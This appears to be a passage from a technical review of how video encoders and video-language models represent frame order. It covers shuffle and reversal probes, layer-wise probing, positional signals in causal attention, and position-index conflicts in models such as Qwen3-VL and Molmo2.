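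The test set has 51 scenes, so an accuracy of 35.29% means 18 correct, and each scene is worth almost two percentage points. If accuracy doesn't change, the probe may have got the same 18 scenes right both times, or it may have lost six of them and gained six others.

A confidence interval for the change has to take these exchanges into account. If shuffling loses $b$ scenes and gains $c$ out of $n$, the approximate 95% interval is

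$$\frac{c-b}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

With $b=c=6$ and $n=51$, the estimate is zero and the margin is $1.96\times\sqrt{12}/51$, or about 13 percentage points. The true effect could then be anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 13 points. If all 18 scenes had changed places with 18 others ($b=c=18$), the margin would be 23 points. The published score doesn't show how many scenes changed, so it isn't enough to calculate the actual interval.

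V-JEPA 2 lost 9.8 points, or five scenes, with the same kind of probe. If six scenes changed in each direction for V-JEPA 2.1, its interval includes a 9.8-point loss, and the results would give little reason to think the two encoders differ.

An experiment can show that an effect is smaller than an amount researchers consider negligible, but not that it is exactly zero. Researchers should choose this margin before the test and claim "no change" only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. If they choose 5 points, and 12 in every 51 scenes change as in the example, they would need about 360 test scenes. Punzo and colleagues had 253 for training, validation and testing together. With the same rate of change, the 989 test pairs in MVP would allow a margin of 3 points.

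This calculation covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test scenes. Retraining the probe with a different random seed can also change the result. V-JEPA 2's attentive probe scored 78.4% on IntPhys2 in the run that Punzo and colleagues used for the controls, but averaged 66.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. The shuffle is random too. A convincing null result would require repeating the comparison with several trained probes and several shuffles of each clip, and reporting how much the difference varies.

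The attentive probe on V-JEPA 2.1 also got 31 scenes correct both with and without shuffling. This adds some support, but both probes used the same encoder and the same 51 scenes. The MLP dropped from 20 correct scenes to 15 after shuffling. It received averaged vectors from the same layer as the linear probe, so shuffling must have changed those vectors even though the linear probe's score stayed the same.

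### Clips played backwards

Reversal is a more specific test than shuffling, because it keeps the motion smooth and often turns one recognisable action into another. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) applied it to four frozen encoders with about 300 million weights each: V-JEPA 2.1, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism, which Google trained partly by matching videos with text. They trained an attentive probe of the same size on each encoder, using Something-Something-v2, whose 174 classes include opposites such as pushing something from left to right and from right to left.

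They tested the probes on 1,738 clips, first intact and then with ten disturbances:

- three ways of reordering the clip, by shuffling whole segments, interleaving frames or shuffling all frames at random
- three still videos, which repeat the first, middle or last frame
- three kinds of noise in place of the video
- reversal of the whole clip

On intact clips, the probes scored 63.6% for V-JEPA 2.1, 61.6% for V-JEPA 2, 43.5% for VideoMAEv2 and 20.6% for VideoPrism. With noise, all four fell to chance.

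Alrasheed and colleagues separated the effects of coarse and fine order by measuring how similar an encoder's output stayed when they rearranged the clip. They attributed the drop in similarity from shuffling segments to coarse order, and the additional drop from shuffling individual frames to fine order. The drop from shuffling segments was larger than the additional drop for every encoder, and they concluded that segment-level coherence is the main temporal cue.

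Accuracy, by contrast, suggests that the order within segments matters a good deal for the answers. All four probes lost fairly little accuracy with shuffled segments but much more with interleaved frames. The two measures can give different results because similar vectors don't guarantee similar predictions. In a test from the same paper that blanked out half of each clip in small blocks, VideoPrism's vectors kept a similarity above 0.98 to the originals, but its accuracy fell to 2.7%.

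Similarity has another weakness as a test of order. Alrasheed and colleagues compared the original and reversed clips token by token. If they compared tokens in the same time slot, they matched the original clip's first frame with its last, which may look different. An image encoder that ignores order would then also give a low similarity. For example, the three-frame clip used earlier, with vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), has an average cosine similarity of only 0.63 to its reversal.

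When reversing the frames changed a model's prediction, Alrasheed and colleagues checked whether the new answer was the opposite action, such as pulling instead of pushing. The V-JEPA models switched to the opposite most often. The same was true on EGTEA Gaze+, a dataset of kitchen activities filmed from the cook's point of view, for which the paper gives exact figures. The table includes the original V-JEPA.

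| Encoder | Accuracy, intact clips | Changed answers that were opposites | Similarity to reversed clip | Opposite actions, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 64.3% | 79.8% | 0.367 | 67.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 77.1% | 0.366 | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 0.482 | 63.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 60.9% | 0.565 | 56.8% |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 42.5% | 0.851 | 60.7% |

An inaccurate probe is less likely to switch to exactly the opposite action, because it often misclassifies the original action. This could explain part of VideoPrism's low figure. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since V-JEPA was 15 points less accurate than V-JEPA 2.1 but switched to the opposite action almost as often.

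Alrasheed and colleagues infer that the encoders learned the direction of time in pretraining, because the encoders' weights stayed frozen afterwards. But the probe could have learned it instead, since it had about 16 million weights and was trained on labelled examples of opposite actions. If the tokens contain their positions, the probe could learn to compare early frames with late ones even if the encoder did not represent direction.

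The last column comes from a stricter test, which uses a linear probe on averaged vectors to distinguish 17 pairs of actions that involve the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. Guessing gives 50%. All three V-JEPA encoders did better than the other two, but their scores of 63% to 68% are modest. Some of that accuracy may come from single frames because, as Alrasheed and colleagues point out, the two actions in a pair end in different states.

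The amount of pretraining data made little difference. V-JEPA 2 trained on about eleven times as many clips as V-JEPA, yet reversing the frames affected both almost identically. Alrasheed and colleagues therefore attribute the differences between encoder families to the training objective. This is plausible, but the families also differ in data, image resolution and clip length.

### Why V-JEPA 2.1 looks different in the two studies

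V-JEPA 2.1's results on the IntPhys2 physics test didn't seem to depend on frame order, yet reversing a clip often switched the predicted action to its opposite. These results are compatible because a probe may recognise an impossible event from an unordered set of frames, for example if an object has one shape in some frames and another shape in the rest. It can't distinguish pushing left from pushing right this way, because both clips may contain much the same frames.

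The studies also used different measures. Punzo and colleagues counted correct scenes, so gains could cancel losses. Alrasheed and colleagues looked at what each changed prediction had changed to, which prevents such cancelling. They also used far more test clips and a smaller V-JEPA 2.1, with 300 million weights compared with 1.85 billion in the physics study.

The studies agree that V-JEPA 2.1 seems to depend on order less than V-JEPA 2 does. With an attentive probe on MVP, shuffling the frames lowered its score by 13.8 points, compared with 29.6 for V-JEPA 2. On Something-Something-v2, its vectors changed less when the clip ran backwards (a similarity of 0.578, compared with 0.408 for V-JEPA 2) and when a single frame replaced the whole clip (0.603, compared with 0.343). Alrasheed and colleagues hypothesize that longer clips and higher resolution give V-JEPA 2.1 more information about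 appearance to rely on.

### Which layers contain information about time?

In the physics study, probe scores were usually lowest in the early layers and highest in the middle or late ones. For V-JEPA 2, the MLP's score on MVP rose from 51.6% a quarter of the way through the network to 86.3% at the end. The study probed only four depths, so it can't show exactly where the information appears.

In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of two V-JEPA 2 encoders and one VideoMAEv2 encoder. They averaged all the tokens in each clip and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 50%.

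For 15 kinds of camera movement, such as panning left or zooming in, the average AUC was between 90.2% and 93.8%. Scores were already high a fifth of the way through the networks and usually peaked at 60 to 70% depth. Detecting abnormal events in synthetic videos was harder, with an AUC of 62.1% to 68.4%. In the V-JEPA 2 encoders, the best layers for this task were deeper, at about 80 to 85%. Musa and colleagues suggest that recognising an abnormal event requires the encoder to combine information about objects, actions and the scene.

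A pan to the left becomes a pan to the right when the clip runs backwards, so the result for camera movement is relevant to whether encoders use order. The averaged vectors probably contain some information about the direction of the pan. The more negative examples were pans in the opposite direction, the more the task required this information. The encoder could also get the direction from movement between the two frames in each token, without using longer-range order.

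Musa and colleagues also followed individual clips through the layers of V-JEPA 2. In the middle layers, the vectors for successive moments formed a smooth curve that tracked the camera's movement. This is weak evidence that the encoder represents order, because neighbouring frames look alike, so an image encoder might produce a smooth curve too.

On IntPhys2, the AUC was close to 50% at every layer, whereas linear probes in the physics study got 31% to 51% of scenes right when chance was 17%. These results can both be true because AUC also compares clips from different scenes, while the physics study compared only clips from the same scene. Suppose a probe gives a possible and an impossible clip scores of 5 and 4 in one scene, and 1 and 0 in another. It ranks the clips correctly within both scenes, but the possible clip from the second scene scores lower than the impossible clip from the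 first, so the AUC is 75%. With many scenes that differ greatly in their overall scores, the AUC can be close to 50% even if the ranking within each scene is usually right.

### From the encoder to the language model

When a video encoder feeds a language model, information about playback direction may be available at one stage and missing at another. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* trained linear probes at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL to tell forward clips from backward ones. The data contained 1,300 clips and their reversals, with both versions of each clip kept on the same side of the train-test split. The table shows accuracy on 400 test videos, averaged over three training runs.

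| Stage | Probe's input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | One vector per time slot, joined in order | 73.1% |
| Projector | One vector per time slot, joined in order | 71.3% |
| Language model, layer 3 | Last video token | 66.2% |
| Language model, layer 9 | Last video token | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | Last video token | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | Last video token | 53.0% |

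The paper cites the first score as evidence that the vision encoder represents the direction of time. But joining the vectors in order lets the probe compare early and late frames by itself, even if the encoder processed every slot separately. The paper's measurements suggest this may be what happened, because they show no attention between time slots in any of the encoder's 32 layers, although the appendix describes four of those layers as mixing information across the whole clip. Each slot covers two frames, but the step that merges them treats both almost identically, which largely averages out the movement between them.

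The same encoder also did poorly on camera movement. A linear probe distinguished four movements, two zooms and two pans, with 39.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. Musa and colleagues used different videos and scores, so one can't compare the figures directly. Still, one would expect this contrast if V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 combine information across frames and the Qwen2.5-VL encoder mostly doesn't.

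The probes in the language model don't have this problem with fixed slots, because each received only the last video token, which can contain information from all the earlier ones. In layers 3 and 9, that token evidently contained some information about direction. By layer 18, a linear probe's accuracy was indistinguishable from chance, with a margin of error of about 5 points for 400 videos.

The paper concludes that the language model's priors about how events normally unfold override the direction of time. The probes show only that direction was no longer linearly decodable from one token. The later layers might have moved it to other tokens or stored it in a nonlinear form. A probe on the token that produces the answer, like the one Luan and colleagues used, would show whether direction reaches that token in Qwen2.5-VL.

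## Where can order come from when positional encodings are removed?

Causal attention can supply order by itself. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compared language models pretrained with and without positional encodings. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better. The causal models have 1.3 billion weights. The masked models use bidirectional attention to fill in hidden words, which is a different task, so the two columns can't be compared.

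| Positional encoding | Causal model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sines and cosines | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Without positional encodings, the causal model did almost as well as the one with learned positions, while the masked model failed to learn the task. The gap between the causal model without encodings and the best alternative, ALiBi, shrank from 2.2 to 0.6 as the models grew from 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. The gap widened with longer texts, from 0.3 at 256 tokens to 0.8 at 2,048.

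Haviv and colleagues then froze the causal models and trained a probe at each layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token held. In the model without positional encodings, the probe did no better than a random baseline at the first layer, but by the fourth layer it could estimate positions. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned positional encodings. The probe was a two-layer nonlinear network, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe could predict the positions.

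The model's average loss on a token chosen at random from each text rose from about 4 to about 11 when all the tokens before it were shuffled, so the model's predictions depend heavily on word order. But they may not depend on the absolute positions that the probe decoded, because a model that only tracked which words were neighbours would also do badly on shuffled text.

### Variance that shrinks along the sequence

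Haviv and colleagues conjectured that a causal model can work out a token's position from the number of tokens it can attend to. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) derives one way this could happen. Chi, Fan and colleagues analysed a causal transformer with random weights and random input vectors, so neither training nor word meaning could contribute.

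At the start of training, the weights are small, so the attention scores are all close to zero and the softmax gives nearly equal weight to every token it can see. With vectors of 768 numbers and 12 heads, the scores have a variance of only about 0.008. The token at position $m$ sees $m$ tokens, including itself, and its attention output is therefore roughly the average of their value vectors:

$$o_m\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m}v_n .$$

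An average of $m$ independent random numbers has $1/m$ of the variance of a single one. In Chi and colleagues' set-up, after the heads' results pass through the output matrix, each entry of the vector at position $m$ has a variance of about $0.094/m$. The variance is about 0.094 at the first position, 0.0094 at the tenth and 0.00094 at the hundredth, so the typical size of the output indicates how many tokens came before.

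A residual connection carries this signal to the next step. Chi and colleagues show that the variance of individual entries generally still depends on position after the transformer rescales each vector to a standard overall size. In a bidirectional model, every token averages over the whole sequence, so the variance is the same at every position, which fits the failure of the masked models.

The signal is strongest near the beginning. The variance halves from position 1 to position 2 but falls by only 0.2% from position 500 to position 501. This may be why Haviv and colleagues' probe was more accurate for early tokens, and it suggests that very long texts would be difficult for such a model.

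A linear probe can't read this signal directly, because the vectors average zero at every position. Any weighted sum of their entries also averages zero, and only its spread changes with position. Like Haviv and colleagues, Chi and colleagues used a nonlinear probe. When they tested it on random, frozen networks given sequences of 512 random vectors, its error fell as they added layers.

In a pretrained model without positional encodings, the lowest layer still had nearly equal attention weights and a variance that shrank with position, but the higher layers did not match the theory.

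Variance alone indicates how many tokens came before, but not their order. Once each token's vector depends on its position, however, later layers can combine that position with the token's content. Swapping two words then changes their vectors as well as their order, as in the earlier two-token example with a causal mask.

### Vectors that resemble their neighbours

In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) proposed a second mechanism that starts from the same averages. The token at position 4 averages the first four value vectors and the token at position 5 averages the first five, so the two averages share most of their vectors. The token at position 16 averages the first four with twelve others, so its average has less in common with the one at position 4.

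If the value vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the attention weights are equal, one can calculate the similarity exactly. For positions $m<n$, the averages have lengths $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/\sqrt n$, and their dot product is $m\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{n}=\frac{1}{n}$. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore

$$\cos(o_m,o_n)=\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt{mn}}=\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} .$$

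Position 4 has a similarity of 0.89 to position 5, 0.82 to position 6 and 0.50 to position 16. A network that compared these vectors could in principle put the tokens in order.

Zuo and colleagues measured how often a token's vector was more similar to the nearer of two earlier tokens than to the farther one. Random vectors would score about 0.5. They trained small six-layer causal transformers on four tasks that require positions, such as adding numbers and reversing a string of digits. Before training, the scores were about 0.5 for the word vectors and at least 0.97 after the first attention layer. After training, the scores were between 0.96 and 0.99 in the second and third layers and between 0.76 and 0.85 in the last layer. The pattern mostly disappeared when they initialised the networks with weights ten times larger than usual, probably because attention was then no longer spread evenly.

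The same kind of score, applied to the variance of the vectors, gave less regular results for the trained models. In the string-reversal model, for example, the score was 0.98 in the first layer, 0.61 in the second and 0.93 in the third.

Zuo and colleagues also compared the two signals as inputs to a nonlinear position probe. To stop the probe memorising particular strings, they trained it on the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on 0 to 4. In almost every layer, the probe did best when given the similarity between a token's vector and the last token's vector. But this input gives the probe a comparison that the network might not make. They add that neither signal predicts position perfectly, although some of the models solve position-dependent tasks perfectly, so the two mechanisms probably don't explain everything.

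Both studies show that position information is available in a causal network, but neither tested whether removing its proposed signal would change the model's answers.

### Turning rotary encoding off in a trained model

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (July 2026) found more order information in Llama 3.1 8B with rotary encoding switched off than with it on. The model was trained with rotary encoding, and the study switched it off only when running the model on ten random sequences of 94,000 tokens each. For each attention head, the study found the main direction of variation in the value vectors for one sequence, then tested how well that direction tracked order in the other nine. The result doesn't show what a model pretrained without rotary encoding would have learned.

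The study found little order information in an untrained copy of the model, with or without rotary encoding. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chi and colleagues' result, because projecting vectors onto one direction is a linear measurement, which would miss a signal that exists only in the variance.

The same paper tested whether the model uses such a direction. It gave the model a whole novel, followed by two 50-word passages, and asked which passage came first. Removing one attention head's time direction while the model was processing the two passages lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance. Strengthening the direction raised accuracy by up to 9%. Rotary encoding stayed on throughout this task, because switching it off changes the model's outputs so much that its mistakes would be hard to interpret. Order was more decodable without rotary encoding, but nobody has shown that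 the model could recall it better.

Results differ for models pretrained with less positional encoding. *Shifting Mechanisms* examined three versions of a model with 665 million weights. The first used rotary encoding and full causal attention in every layer. The second restricted attention in alternate layers to a window of 128 tokens. The third did the same and also omitted rotary encoding from the layers with full attention.

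The task was to find which box held a given object. The study copied internal vectors from one prompt into another. The prompts were chosen so that a model would give different replies depending on whether it looked up the answer by its place in the list or by content. The ratio of place-based to content-based replies was 0.30 in the first model, 0.40 with the restricted window alone, and 0.14 when the full-attention layers also had no rotary encoding. Linear probes suggested that this last model represented positions less well.

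The full-attention layers still had a causal mask, but it evidently didn't replace everything rotary encoding had provided. The same division appeared in 22 larger published models. The ratio was at least 0.59 in every model with uniform rotary encoding and at most 0.53 in every model that varied the encoding between layers. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison of the three small models is better evidence about the cause.

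### Reversed frames in a causal video model

Causal attention can also give a language model the order of video frames. As described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that reversing the frames while keeping the original position indices hurt Qwen2.5-VL's performance far more than reversing only the indices. They tested the 7B model on TempCompass, a set of questions about actions, speed, direction, changes in objects and the order of events. The model received eight frames from each clip and merged them into four time slots.

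Their explanation is that the tokens of each slot can attend to earlier slots but not to later ones, so information about earlier events builds up towards the end of the clip. They tested this by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens, in five neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention from frames to earlier frames lowered scores most around layer 10, by 4 to 6 points. Blocking attention from the question to the frames had the largest effect around layer 15. Blocking attention from the token that produces the answer to the frames had almost no effect, apparently because the question's tokens already contained the necessary information.

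When the question could attend only to the last slot, scores usually fell by less than 2 points. When it could attend only to the first, scores on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 8 points. On yes-or-no questions whose answers change when a clip runs backwards, reversing the frames inverted this pattern, whether or not the position indices were also reversed. The last slot's importance therefore doesn't come only from the picture it contains.

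Video tokens made little difference to accuracy in the late layers. When Shi and colleagues removed all of them from layers 20 to 28, accuracy on each kind of question changed by at most 0.2 points.

These experiments are good evidence that Qwen2.5-VL gets order from causal attention, although a lower probability for the original answer is not enough to show that the model followed the reversed frames.

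### Scoring both possible answers

Rahman applied the two-way scoring described earlier to seven models. This scoring works only if the options include both the forward and the reversed answer. TVBench, a set of questions about videos, has a moving-direction task whose four options combine up or down with left or right. If an object moves up and to the left, reversing the clip changes the correct answer from "up and left" to "down and right", and the other two options are wrong either way. Random guessing would pick each option 25% of the time.

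The table shows results for 232 of these questions, all with clips played backwards. In the first column of results, the position indices matched the reversed sequence. In the other two columns, each frame kept its original index.

| Model | Matching indices: reversed answer | Original indices: reversed answer | Original indices: forward answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
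| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2 8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

With matching indices, both families usually described the backward motion correctly, so reversed clips weren't too strange for them to process. Changing only the indices made Molmo2 switch to the forward answer, while Qwen3-VL still followed the order in which the frames arrived. In a second task, about changes between scenes, guessing would give each answer 50% of the time. Qwen3-VL gave the reversed answer 69% of the time, and Molmo2 gave the forward answer 85 to 88% of the time.

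A third task, about which action came first, couldn't test Qwen3-VL because the model was right only 55 to 57% of the time on reversed clips with matching indices, where guessing would give 50%. The model seems to find everyday actions in reverse difficult even without a conflict.

Molmo2 can distinguish forward motion from backward motion even though its video tokens attend in both directions, so not all video models get order from causal attention.

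PerceptionLM, the third family, uses causal attention throughout, so it could have followed the frames as Qwen3-VL does. But on questions about how something in the clip changed, it gave the forward answer 71 to 72% of the time and the reversed answer only 19 to 22%. A causal mask makes the order of the input available to a model, but the model may still rely more on its positional encoding. Rahman points out that PerceptionLM numbers its tokens in one sequence, like Molmo2, while Qwen3-VL has separate axes for time and space. The families also differ in training, so the comparison can't establish which difference matters.

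### Expectations about how events run

A model might also give the forward answer because it is biased towards events running forwards. Rahman checked this with 95 reversed but otherwise unchanged clips from TempCompass. The Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL models were 21 to 33 points less accurate on these than on the originals, and when they were wrong, they gave the forward answer about twice as often as they would have if their errors were random. For example, they described a reversed video of a building's construction as showing construction, not demolition.

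This expectation was about equally strong in the two families, so it can't explain why the families responded differently to the conflict. The smallest PerceptionLM didn't show this expectation but still gave the forward answer 72% of the time when the indices ran forwards.

Questions that can be answered from a single frame are another problem, because reversing a clip leaves each frame unchanged. On TempCompass questions about change, Qwen3-VL gave the forward answer more often than the reversed one, which seemed to contradict the TVBench results. Rahman then kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly from the full video but not from one frame. On the remaining questions, the 8B model gave the reversed answer 24 points more often than the forward one (95% confidence interval 1 to 45), and the 4B model gave it 1 point more often (−21 to +23). TempCompass therefore gives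 only weak support for the claim that Qwen3-VL follows the frames, and the main evidence comes from TVBench. Molmo2 almost always preferred the forward answer on both sets of questions.

### Why shuffling couldn't separate the models

Shuffling the frames gives the same wrong order to a model that relies on position indices and to one that relies on the order of arrival, because the indices stay with the slots instead of moving with the frames. Usually, no answer option describes the scrambled events either, so one can't check whether a model followed them. The table shows accuracy on all of TempCompass.

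| Model | Intact | Frames shuffled | Frames shuffled with their indices | Only indices shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 4B | 72.8% | 54.5% | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 71.0% | 56.6% | 61.1% | 67.1% |

The ordinary shuffle lowered accuracy by 18 points for Molmo2 and 14 for Qwen3-VL, but the last two columns show that the models handle order differently. Molmo2 recovered almost all of its loss when each frame kept its own index, and shuffling only the indices hurt it about as much as shuffling only the frames. Qwen3-VL recovered less than a third of its loss when frames kept their indices, and shuffling only the indices had a fairly small effect.

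### A record of order that builds up across layers

Rahman also used linear probes to find where Qwen3-VL 4B represents the order of frames. For each frame, Rahman averaged the vectors of its tokens as they entered a given layer of the language model, and trained a logistic regression to predict the frame's position in the clip from this average. Random guessing would be right 9.8% of the time. Rahman trained the probes on intact runs, then applied them without retraining to runs with the frames in the correct order but the position indices reversed.

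| Vectors entering layer | Intact | Indices reversed in all layers | Indices reversed from layer 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 20.4% | 24.8% |
| 8 | 47.1% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 83.5% | 18.0% | 17.5% |

In the intact runs, accuracy rose from 27% entering layer 3 to 84% entering layer 20, so most of the linearly decodable order appeared in the middle of the network. Accuracy did not rise this way with reversed indices.

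The last column comes from activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another. Rahman replaced the video vectors entering layer 3 with those from an intact run, but left the indices reversed in all the layers above. The probe's accuracy fell to the same level within about five layers. Reversing the indices had lowered the model's accuracy on TempCompass from 70.3% to 65.5%, and it was still 65.5% after the patch. In the 8B model, the patch recovered only 0.6 points.

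Damage from shuffled frames was much easier to repair. Replacing the video vectors at the first layer with those from an intact run restored Molmo2 and PerceptionLM completely. Qwen3-VL came within 1.6 points of full recovery, and recovered fully when Rahman patched the first three layers, where its vision encoder adds further features. This is close to undoing the shuffle, so the success is unsurprising. The failure with reversed indices is more informative because it shows that the harm came from the position signal that each later layer applies again.

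Rahman concludes that attention guided by positions builds the record of frame order in the middle layers, and that the model never builds this record when the indices are reversed. The first claim is plausible, but establishing the second would require training new probes on the reversed-index runs.

The probe also seems to decode a frame's slot rather than its content. When Rahman shuffled the frames but left the indices in place, a probe trained on the intact runs still identified the slot 80.0% of the time, but the frame's original place in the clip only 1.3% of the time.

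Qwen3-VL's answers don't seem to depend much on this record. Reversing the indices reduced the probe's accuracy at layer 20 from 84% to 18%, but the model lost only about 5 points on TempCompass. On the moving-direction task, its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.6%. This fits the finding that Qwen3-VL mainly follows the order in which frames arrive. It is also another case where a highly decodable signal contributed little to the answer.

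### How far the results extend

All the video models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion weights, and larger ones might rely on the two sources of order differently. The evidence about bidirectional attention comes from Molmo2 alone. Backward clips with forward indices are artificial, so the results show which source a model follows when the two conflict, but not how often it would make mistakes on ordinary videos.

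The interventions and probes apply to the language model that receives the video tokens, not to the vision encoder before it. In a bidirectional encoder such as V-JEPA 2, neither the shrinking variance nor the similarity between neighbours could supply order without temporal positions. Both could arise in LeVJEPA, because its block-causal attention makes each successive frame average over more patches. Removing the positional encodings from such an encoder would not be enough to remove order.
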